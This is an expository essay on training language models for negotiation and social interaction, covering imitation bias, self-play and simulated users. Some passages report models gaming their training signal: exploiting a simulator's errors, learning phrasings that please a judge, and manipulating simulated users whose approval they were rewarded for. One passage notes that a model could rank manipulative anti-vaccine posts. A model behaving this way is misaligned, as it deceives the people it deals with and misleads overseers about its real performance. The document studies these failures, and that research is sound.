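In a social version of this problem, a model that opens a negotiation with a threat might then act as if the other person were probably weak, because people who made threats in its training text usually had grounds for them. It might then hold out for a price it has no chance of getting.

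Ortega and colleagues point out that the bias would remain even if the archive contained every possible conversation, because the hidden reasons behind the expert's choices would still be missing. They describe two things that do help. An expert can watch the model act and say what he would have done in its place. Text can also be rich enough to reveal the hidden facts, in which case the error becomes negligible. Long documents with a lot of background come closer to this than a bare exchange of offers.

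### Learning how to experiment

A model that can't tell from written records whether threats work might still learn how to find out. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a program that had only watched an expert run experiments could later run its own.

The first test used five quantities, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them in every round. The expert changed each quantity in turn, watched what happened to the others, and used the results to push one chosen quantity as high as possible. The program trained only by imitating recordings of the expert, and D did not influence E in any of them. The researchers then let the program act in rounds where D was the strongest influence on E. It discovered the link through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices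 matched the ideal strategy more closely than they matched rules of thumb based on correlations. In a harder version with ten quantities, only five of which mattered in each round, it learned to test just those five, even when it had never seen that combination tested.

They also tried Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. In this game, one property (colour, shape or texture) secretly determined which object won, and a player could alter objects to find out which property it was. The prompt contained four worked examples that covered only two of the three properties. Chinchilla could extend the strategy to the third, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

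Lampinen and colleagues conclude that written records can contain experimental data as well as observations. The data in a scientific paper are still experimental when somebody else reads them. If the negotiators in the invented archive had tossed a coin to decide whether to make each threat, the archive would show 45 per cent in both columns, and any reader could learn that threats don't work. The internet holds many records of roughly this kind, including published trials of fundraising letters and canvassing scripts, often with a discussion of why one version did better.

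The test environments were very small, with a handful of variables and experiments that were easy to run, and the paper stresses that active learning is often more effective than watching. The program also had to be able to experiment when it was put to use, and in a negotiation a model can do little more than ask a few probing questions.

### Forecasting the results of experiments on people

When social scientists assign people at random to different messages or programmes, they measure the "do" quantity. Having a model forecast their results therefore directly tests whether it has learned more from its training than who tends to say what to whom.

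For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of the material, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, which matched or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review of this kind of research, notes that the accuracy extended to unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read about.

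A high correlation means that the model put the effects in roughly the right order, but it could still have got their size wrong. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the version published in *Nature* that GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. This error matters a great deal to a government deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost, but less to a manipulator who only needs to know which of ten messages works best. Bickley also reports that the researchers tested whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine, and a model may be able to rank such posts even if it refuses to write them.

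Newer models are better at predicting the size of effects. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the plans that economists file before running a study, and scored the forecasts against results that came out after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for simply predicting the average effect found in the other papers. On the same questions, its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1 and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Where Astra forecast one effect to be 0.10 larger than another, the real difference averaged about 0.086, so its forecasts exaggerated differences only slightly. The ranges it gave were also about as reliable as stated.

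Training on more records of human behaviour can improve such predictions further. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million answers that 400,491 people had given in 210 past experiments. In studies it had not seen, its predictions were 26 per cent closer to the real spread of answers than those of the same model without this training, and 13 per cent closer than those of the much larger GPT-4o. The model learned without talking to anyone, using real people's answers that other researchers had already paid to collect.

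Other researchers are more doubtful. The 2025 review lists blind spots in predictions that involve gender, ethnicity or social norms. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that simulated participants sometimes approximate human behaviour but are unreliable. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states another objection in its title, and the negotiation archive supports it. A model that reproduced the archive perfectly, with 60 per cent concessions after threats and 30 per cent without, would look realistic but be wrong about the effect of threats. The objection applies less to Vivalt's results and the GPT-4 study, since both compared forecasts with measured effects.

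Together, these results are strong evidence against the idea that a model trained mostly on records can learn only correlations. They don't show how the models make their forecasts. The models may draw on the many published experiments in their training text, or on a more general picture of how people react. The models also forecast average responses across hundreds or thousands of people, usually after a single message or programme, which is a different task from choosing the sixth remark in an argument with one particular person.

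### How copying errors add up

Long conversations create a further problem for a model that learned by copying. Suppose a model trained on a skilled negotiator's transcripts makes an ill-judged remark that infuriates the other party. The negotiator rarely made anyone furious, so the transcripts contain few examples of how to calm people down, and the model's next remark is more likely to be wrong too.

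Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let T be the number of turns and ε the probability that the copy errs on a turn in the situations the expert gets into. If a bad turn costs at most 1, then

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

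A conversation of T turns has roughly T chances for a first mistake, each with probability ε, and each mistake could spoil up to T turns. This gives a bound of about T²ε lost turns, and in some problems the loss is that large. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a conversation of 20 turns could lose the equivalent of 4 turns, and a conversation of 100 turns could be lost entirely.

Ross and colleagues propose live correction as a remedy. The learner acts, the expert says what he would have done in each situation the learner reached, and these answers join the training data for the next round. The extra loss is then about uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and ε is now measured over situations that the learner reaches. If u is 1, the loss is 0.2 turns in the 20-turn conversation and 1 turn in the 100-turn conversation. This helps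 only if mistakes are recoverable. After an unforgivable insult even the expert can't save the deal, so u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

For years, theorists took this to show that copying from records was inherently worse than learning with a live teacher. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the gap often vanishes if training uses the logarithmic penalty, which is the one used in pretraining. They look at the share of conversations in which the copy departs from the expert at any point. If that share is 1 per cent, the copy can lose at most 1 per cent of the largest possible reward, however long the conversations are. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected loss is at most

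8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded conversations, R is the largest total reward, |Π| is the number of strategies the model could represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. T doesn't appear. If the only reward is a deal at the end, length makes no difference, and if every turn can earn a point, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, as it does with live correction. In the authors' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse.

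The result assumes that the same parameters operate at every step, which is true of language models. It also assumes that some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly, which is much more doubtful when the "expert" is all the people who wrote the training text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that without such a setting, errors can again grow with length. This holds for any training method that adds up penalties token by token, so switching to another penalty of that kind won't remove the problem. People are also inconsistent, and Foster and colleagues show that copying an inconsistent expert takes more data. To halve the error, a developer may need four times as many transcripts instead of twice as many. When every turn counts, the number of transcripts needed can grow with T², even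 with a live teacher.

Pretraining has one advantage over training on a single expert's transcripts because the internet is full of conversations that went wrong, including some that somebody rescued. These give a model at least some examples of furious people calming down. But if the rescuer knew something that isn't in the text, the bias that Ortega and colleagues describe remains, however large the model or the archive. All these guarantees measure the copy against the expert, so at most they ensure a negotiator as good as the one in the transcripts.

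## Practice against copies of itself

Self-play can make a model better than the people in its training transcripts, because it tries moves that nobody has recorded and keeps the ones that work, as AlphaZero did in chess. If the method also worked for bargaining, a developer could run millions of practice negotiations and pay only for the computing.

The developer has copies of the same model play a full game against each other and records the moves and the result. Training then makes the winner's moves more likely in the situations where they occurred, and the loser's less likely. The updated model plays the next round against copies of itself, often with some older versions as extra opponents. After enough rounds the model plays well against itself, but whether it also plays well against people depends on the game.

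### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a two-player game where one side wins exactly what the other loses, there is a mathematical reason why practice against a copy carries over. Suppose self-play has reached a pair of strategies, x* for the model and y* for its opponent, from which neither side can gain by switching. Let u(x, y) be the model's average score, so that the opponent's is −u(x, y). A human opponent who plays some other strategy y can't do better against x* than y* does, and whatever he loses by it the model gains. Therefore

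u(x*, y) ≥ u(x*, y*) = v.

In an evenly balanced two-player zero-sum game, a model that plays a minimax strategy will not lose on average to anyone, including people whose style it has never met. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) credits this guarantee for the success of self-play without human data at chess, Go and poker.

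In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the equilibrium strategy x* is to choose each move at random with equal probability. This averages zero against a world champion, and also against an opponent who always plays rock, whom a player could beat every round by playing paper. The strategy guarantees that a player won't lose on average, but a player who wants to profit from people's weaknesses still has to learn what they are.

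A trained network also only approximates x*. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned the board game Diplomacy entirely by self-play. In a two-player version, it beat top human players with an average score of 78 per cent over 26 games, after a correction for luck. But a second program, which the researchers trained to exploit DORA, beat it about 90 per cent of the time. So even in the kind of game that most favours self-play, an opponent who can practise against the model may find weaknesses.

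### When the other player is a partner

The proof doesn't hold if the other player's losses aren't the model's gains. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, a program that would get 3 points against a perfect opponent gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the program tries for a joint prize of 8 points, but the human makes the wrong move and both get 1, the worst possible result.

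Coordination can fail even when the human makes no mistake. Two people who meet in a corridor can both step to their left or both to their right, and either works. Copies of one model will settle on one of these and never collide, but a stranger may have settled on the other. Language is the extreme case. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that programs that invented a way of talking to each other from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

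Most bargaining mixes the two kinds of game. The buyer and seller of a car have opposite interests in the price, but both lose if they fail to agree. The ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics, reduces this to a single offer. One player proposes how to divide £10, in whole pounds, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If he rejects it, neither gets anything.

In self-play, the copy in the responder's seat gets £1 if it accepts an offer of £1 and nothing if it refuses, so it learns to accept. The copy in the proposer's seat then learns that £1 is enough. It keeps £9 every time, and its training record looks perfect. (Real training runs can get stuck at a higher offer, if the proposer gives up low offers before the responder has learned to take them.)

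Now suppose that people accept £1 only 20 per cent of the time and £4 95 per cent of the time. These rates are illustrative. The offers then earn the proposer, on average,

- £1 offer: 0.20 × £9 = £1.80
- £4 offer: 0.95 × £6 = £5.70

Measured rejection rates are less extreme but lead to the same choice. In 2004 the economists Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen pooled 75 results from ultimatum experiments and found that proposers offered 40 per cent on average and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Colin Camerer's textbook *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003) says that people reject offers below about 20 per cent roughly half the time. At that rate the £1 offer would earn £4.50 on average, still less than the £5.70 from the higher offer. The £1 offer would earn more only if people accepted it more than 63 per cent of the time.

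More self-play wouldn't correct the error, because the copies never reject £1 and so never produce the evidence that people do.

### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues looked for the same failure in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and score 20 points whenever they put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, and deliver it in a dish. The researchers trained one program by self-play and another in a population of programs that played with each other. For comparison, they recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate the players in half of those games. They then trained a third program to cook with that model.

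Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each person paired with one kind of program. Of the three programs, the one that had practised with the imitation human did best in three kitchens and roughly tied for best in the other two. In some kitchens it also outscored pairs of people.

The self-play program had habits that made it hard to work with. In one kitchen it used only the top pot, so it waited there for soup while the human filled the bottom one. In another it acted as if everyone would walk round the counter in the same direction, and it kept bumping into the human until the human gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which is probably why the gap was smaller with real people than in simulation.

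The imitation human was also more erratic than a self-play partner, so the benefit might have come from variety rather than human behaviour. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since the population of programs was supposed to provide variety and hadn't helped. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) showed that the right kind of variety does help.

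Thirty-two programs each trained by playing with copies of themselves, in separate runs so that each could develop its own habits. Each program was saved at the start of training, halfway to its final score, and at the end, which produced 96 partners ranging from unskilled to expert. A new program then learned to cook with all of them. Because the partners no longer changed, the new program had to adapt to them.

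In a study with 114 people, the program made more deliveries than programs trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model that imitated human play, and people preferred it to all of these. With a test partner that imitated human play, it made 10.6 deliveries per game if it had trained with both unskilled partners and fully trained experts, but only 4.7 if it had trained with the experts alone.

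This is good evidence that a program can learn to work with people without data from them, at least in a small kitchen with a known scoring rule. The comparison with the imitation human is less conclusive, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of them to build the imitation. They also warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number of partners.

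The card game Hanabi tests that warning. Players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with a limited supply of hints, so they have to work out why a partner chose a particular hint. The maximum score is 25. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built test partners from over 100,000 two-player games between people and paired them with programs trained in different ways.

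| Training | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | none | 10.2 |
| Varied partners, as in Strouse and colleagues | none | 14.0 |
| Practice with an imitation human | 1,858 | 19.4 |
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.0 |

Practice with varied partners helped much less here than in the kitchen, even with 144 partners. Practice with an imitation human did better, but off-belief learning, which uses no human data, did best. Its first level produces a program that relies only on what the rules and the visible cards imply, with no private code between partners. Each later level learns to play with the level below.

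So human data isn't always necessary, even for cooperation. But the rules of Hanabi give each hint a literal meaning, such as "these two cards are red", and a program can build on that. When a landlord says "we'll see", the rules of English don't determine whether he means no.

The test partners in that study were programs, and success with programs is a poor guide to what people think of a teammate. In a 2025 study by Siu, Peña and colleagues, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 241 people played Hanabi with various programs and rated them. Excluding a program that moved at random, the correlation between a program's self-play score and its rating was only 0.17. The two programs that scored best with unfamiliar AI partners got low ratings. People also disliked moves that looked foolish, such as discarding a card that the program had enough information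 to identify as playable. However, the programs trained by off-belief learning were among the best liked.

### Alliances in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is closer to politics. Seven players command armies on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. Only one can win outright, so gains and losses still cancel out. But the two-player guarantee doesn't apply, because players can hardly make progress without allies. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and show their intentions only through their moves.

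DORA was very strong in the two-player version but did poorly with seven players. Against six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games, it scored 11 per cent, below the equal share of 14.3. SearchBot scored 1.1 per cent against six copies of DORA. Each program was at a disadvantage among players with different habits. Two DORAs from separate training runs had the same trouble, scoring only 7.5 and 3.2 per cent when each played alone against six copies of the other.

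Bakhtin and colleagues think each run had settled on its own conventions. A supported attack works only if the supporting player names the exact move the attacker makes. Players who always attack from the north will do well together, but a newcomer who supports an attack from the south won't help them.

Starting self-play from a model of human play, as a language model would start from pretraining, is not enough to keep a program playing like people. In the 2022 study, a program that began with networks trained on human games drifted away from human play as training went on, and scored 15 per cent in a mixed group of programs, compared with 13 for DORA. Dizdarević and colleagues found the same kind of drift in Hanabi. Pretraining may teach a language model that people resent a £1 offer, but self-play that rewards only money can undo that learning.

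The more successful remedy keeps the human model in place throughout training, as an anchor. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced each player's reward u with

u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ), where D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)].

Here π(a) is the probability that the player chooses action a, and τ(a) is the probability that a human would, according to a model fitted to human games. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree and grows as the player favours moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. The best policy under this reward chooses each action with a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ), so it follows human play but shifts towards actions with higher payoffs.

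In the ultimatum game, the anchor would apply to the copy that receives the offer. With the illustrative acceptance rates from before and rewards in pounds, the formula gives the following:

| Responder | Accepts £1 | £1 offer earns | Accepts £4 | £4 offer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (illustrative) | 20% | £1.80 | 95% | £5.70 |
| Copy with a strong anchor (λ = 10) | 22% | £1.95 | 97% | £5.80 |
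| Copy with a weak anchor (λ = 0.2) | 97% | £8.76 | 100% | £6.00 |

A proposer who cares only about money learns to offer £4 to the strongly anchored copy, but goes back to offering £1 to the weakly anchored one. The anchor improves the practice partner and leaves the learner free to find the most profitable way of dealing with it.

Bakhtin and colleagues' program, Diplodocus, works on this principle. When planning, it assumes that the players have various values of λ, some close to human habit and others more calculating, but it chooses its own moves with a low λ. The researchers tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent, while DORA averaged 13 per cent. A program that had simply learned to beat an imitation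 of human players averaged 23 per cent.

Each program played 50 games, so the margins of error are about 4 points. The tournament therefore doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than the program that scored 23. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much too large to be luck. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and they also named a version of Diplodocus as the ally they would most like to have.

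Diplodocus played without exchanging messages, but Cicero, which Meta presented in *Science* in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate by text message before they move. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. The part of Cicero that planned moves was trained by anchored self-play. A language model trained on the messages from about 40,000 human games then wrote Cicero's messages based on those plans. Cicero is therefore evidence that self-play can teach a program whom to ally with and when, but it learned how to talk to allies from messages people had written.

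### Half an hour of human driving

Diplodocus and Cicero learned from very large archives of human games. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how little human data an AI needs to learn driving, which also depends on conventions. A car that has practised only with copies of itself may learn to squeeze through gaps that no human driver would expect it to take.

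They first fitted an anchor to recordings of human driving, in some cases only 30 minutes of them. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. Training minimised

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ E[D(τ(·|o) ‖ π_θ(·|o))].

L_PPO is the usual reinforcement-learning term, which falls as the policy earns more reward. The second term is the penalty for straying from human driving, where o is what the car observes, τ is the anchor, π_θ is the policy with parameters θ, and E averages over the situations the car meets during self-play. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in Diplodocus, so the penalty is greatest when the policy gives almost no probability to actions that people often take.

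Self-play ran for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and the whole training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers tested the cars in 10,000 scenes they had not used in training.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
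| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation alone | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation alone | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Anchoring self-play to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 30 hours did no better. The anchored cars kept a greater distance, gave way at junctions, and took 64 steps over an average trip instead of 38. Their worst crashes were milder, but the cars left the road more than twice as often as those trained by self-play alone.

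The human drivers in these tests were recordings. They followed their original paths whatever the car did, and some drove into it from behind, which is why the study counts at-fault collisions separately. The test therefore shows that the anchored car fits in with what people had already done, but not how people would respond to it, which is central to negotiation. On the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

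The 30-minute figure also leaves out the simulator's road maps, starting positions and destinations, which came from Waymo's recordings of actual traffic. Even so, the ratio of simulated to imitated driving is about 1.1 million to one, compared with the 1,000 to one Waymo reported for its own simulation.

The reward mostly determines whether a similar ratio is possible for conversation. A simulator can detect a crash without asking anyone, so self-play could teach the car to drive safely, and the human data only had to show which of many safe styles people use. In a sales conversation, the equivalent of a crash is a customer who feels cheated. Somebody has to decide when that has happened, and no customer is present in self-play.

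### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes OMAR, the most direct attempt so far at conversational self-play. OMAR used SOTOPIA, a collection of invented social situations, each with two characters who have their own background, secret and goal. For example, Sophia wants to sell apples at $2.00 a pound, and Mia, who runs a shop, wants to pay $1.50. There were about 3,200 training situations. A single 7-billion-parameter model played both characters, for up to five turns each. GPT-5 then scored each character on seven criteria, including whether she reached her goal and what happened to the relationship. The total was the reward for everything that character had said.

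Jiang and colleagues could not measure progress by the self-play score, because the model plays both sides and both improve equally. Instead, they had the trained model talk to the original one in 100 conversations. GPT-5, again the judge, gave the trained model moderately higher marks on the criteria used in training. The gains were larger on new criteria, such as persuasion skill, empathy and willingness to compromise. In the apple negotiation, the trained model offered to sell at $1.80 a pound and to arrange delivery if the buyer ordered in bulk.

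No person took part in these conversations or rated them. GPT-5 supplied both the reward and the final marks, so the model may have become better at dealing with people, or only better at writing what GPT-5 rates as good social behaviour. The new criteria don't settle this, because a judge biased towards warm, accommodating language could reward it under any of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compromise in part because the judge gives credit for partly reaching a goal.

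Training also tended to produce faults that people would notice at once, such as models repeating their instructions or mixing several languages. These turns still earned a reward if the conversation ended well. To prevent this, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on good examples, had GPT-5 check every turn and withhold the reward from bad ones, and stopped training when the problem became severe. Without these measures, training failed. They also tried the method on Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which the rules decide who has won, but there too the trained model played only against other models.

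The ultimatum game shows that practice against copies could miss how real people react to an offer. If both copies learn to accept $1.80 and a promise of delivery as a fair deal, and the judge rates it as fair, the model will keep making such offers. A real shopkeeper might find the offer insulting, but that reaction would not affect the reward or the reported gains.

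## Practice against simulated people

A model can practise on a second model that plays a person, such as someone who might be insulted by an offer. Researchers call this second model a simulated user. The developer tries to make it react as a person would, and unlike a self-play partner, it usually stays fixed. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulated users that range from cooperative customers to vague and emotional ones, and lists persuasion among the skills that developers already train this way.

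### How to build a simulated user

The easiest method is to tell an ordinary chatbot to play a person, which requires no human data. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe a typical prompt, which tells the model that it is a human user, gives it a goal, and asks it not to be too detailed. But chatbots are trained to be helpful, so they tend to play cooperative users who write clearly. A developer can make the simulation more realistic by starting each conversation with a real person's message, or by adding a persona, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers.

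The alternative is to fine-tune the simulator on real users' messages, so that it learns to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. Suh and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots.

The assistant is trained the same way with each of these partners. Each practice conversation starts from an aim that another model has extracted from a real conversation. The simulated user is given the aim, but the assistant has to work it out. The user and the assistant take at most five turns each. Two judge models, which are also given the aim, then read the whole conversation, and each gives a score from 0 to 10. The average of the two scores is the reward, which GRPO uses to make better-scoring replies more likely.

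Suppose the simulated user wants a shorter and friendlier email to her landlord, but opens with "can you fix this". In one attempt the assistant corrects the spelling, adds a paragraph and gets a 4. In another it asks what she would like to change, and gets an 8. Training then makes questions of that kind more likely. (The example is invented.)

A developer can also restart a simulated user, which is impossible with a real customer, and compare several pitches on exactly the same listener.

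### How errors add up

A simulator that is nearly right about each reply can still be badly wrong about a long conversation. Suppose its error is at most e per turn, whatever the assistant has said so far. If a real person would accept an offer 30 per cent of the time and the simulated one accepts it 32 per cent of the time, the error on that turn is 0.02. Suppose also that the conversation gets a single score between 0 and 1 at the end.

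Now imagine the same assistant talking to the real person and the simulated one side by side. As long as the two conversations have been identical, the next replies can be paired up so that they differ with a probability of at most e. The chance that the conversations are still identical after T turns is therefore at least (1 − e)ᵀ. If they are identical they get the same score, and if they are not, their scores differ by at most 1. So

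|average score with people − average score with the simulator| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ ≤ eT.

Textbooks such as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) call results of this type the simulation lemma. If e is 0.02, the simple limit eT is 0.10 after 5 turns and 1 after 50 turns. A limit of 1 guarantees nothing, because two scores between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than that.

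The sharper limit, 1 − (1 − e)ᵀ, is not much better, at 0.64 after 50 turns. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this kind of careful accounting gives the best possible limit. Its proof uses an example that is easy to recast as a sales call. Real customers never hang up, simulated ones have a 2 per cent chance of hanging up on every turn, and the assistant scores 1 if the customer is still there at the end. After 50 turns, the average score is 1 with real customers and 0.36 with simulated ones. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from how developers train the simulator, not from better mathematics.

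These limits apply to one fixed assistant. Training picks the assistant that scores best in the simulator, and Lobel and Parr show that this can double the error, because the simulator may score the best assistant too low and the chosen one too high. With e at 0.02 and 5 turns, the chosen assistant could score about 0.19 lower with real people than the best one.

Training also tends to exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose a model can choose from 100 opening lines that each work on half of real customers, and the simulator's estimate for each line has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The line that looks best will appear to work on about 62 per cent of customers. Training will select it and the reward will rise by about 12 points, but sales to real people won't change. If the lines' true success rates also varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, about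 half of the selected line's apparent advantage would be real.

In *LOGIGEN* (2026), one agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) practised with a simulated user set to give very predictable replies, and another practised with the same simulator set to vary them. The first agent's reward rose faster and higher, but its competence at the tasks fell because it had learned which phrasings got a favourable response from that simulator. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) reports that simulated users tend to agree with the assistant even when it is wrong, and a model can also learn to exploit this during training. In other experiments, models trained for simulated users' approval learned to manipulate them.

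### Customers who are too easy

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of simulated users with real people, found that the simulated users erred mostly in the same direction. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a one-way flight or returning an order. Three people did each task with an AI agent running on GPT-5.2, and then 31 simulated users did the same tasks with the same agent.

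Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled the human participants. The score averages six parts: style, how much information the customer gives at a time, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, how often the agent succeeds, and how the customer rates the agent afterwards. For the first four, they compared the rate of a behaviour in the simulator, M, with the human rate, H, using 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H). GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent of theirs, so it scored 48 for politeness. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

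The simulated customers were too cooperative. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. Simulators tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might say only that she needed help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained that it was ridiculous, while simulators politely suggested another approach. These differences made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people, but more with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8 per cent with some of them.

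The simulators also rated the agent too highly after the conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by more than half the scale for human-likeness and by 18 per cent of the scale for the overall score. The benchmark has an automatic check, which compares the final state of the database with the expected one, but people thought 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed it had been successful. A model trained on either the ratings or the check would learn something other than how to satisfy customers.

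Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better at simulating people. In a small trial on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave brought some of its habits closer to theirs but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. Even the four simulators that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human did poorly, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the customer.

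The models in this comparison are now old, and the people were acting too. Someone pretending to have lost a booking may be more patient than someone who has really lost one. The resemblance score also compares averages, whereas the error limit above depends on the response to each message. For example, a simulator could complain as often as people do, but about the wrong things.

### Changing only the simulator

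For training, the important question is whether a model that has practised on a simulator gets better with people. To test this directly, Suh and colleagues trained separate copies of one small assistant, with 3 billion parameters, against different simulated users. The judges and training method were the same every time, and all the main simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

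The researchers then recruited 283 people, who each chose a topic from a list and worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, picked the better reply and continued from there. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants.

The assistant that had practised with the role-playing chatbot won 50.6 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (uncertainty range 46.5 to 54.9), so people had no clear preference between the two. The assistant that had practised with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent against the untrained one (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 per cent against the one that had practised with the chatbot (53.4 to 61.1).

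The role-play training run would not have revealed the failure. That assistant's score with its own practice partner rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator it scored 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained on that simulator. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator also did at least as well with the role-playing simulators as the assistants that had practised with them. A developer can therefore get some warning, without recruiting anyone, by testing a model on a simulator it wasn't trained with, provided that simulator has learned from human data.

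Suh and colleagues compared more kinds of simulator on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and other models check it against a list of requirements.

| Practice partner | Wins over untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins over untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot playing a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Same, with a real opening message | 59.9% | not tested |
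| Chatbot with a persona | 61.3% | not tested |
| Simulator fine-tuned on users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Realistic touches helped less than fine-tuning. A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from human data. With personas, replacing a 14-billion-parameter model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one changed the win rate from 61.3 to 63.3 per cent, which is within the margin of error. With fine-tuning, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised it from 68.4 to 75.0 per cent. A likely reason is that a larger fine-tuned model copies real users more closely, while a larger chatbot writes more fluently, which doesn't make it more like a real user.

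The differences were greatest in creative writing and role-play, and absent in mathematics and coding, where success depends less on reading the user. When both assistants talked to the fine-tuned simulator, the one trained on role-play also fell further behind with each turn, as one would expect if small errors accumulate.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of simulator matters, but the assistants were far smaller than commercial ones and the test measured helpfulness. The user and the assistant were both working towards a good blog post. In a negotiation, the other person has reasons to hide what she wants, and the experiment doesn't show how well a simulator fine-tuned on requests for help would prepare a model for that.

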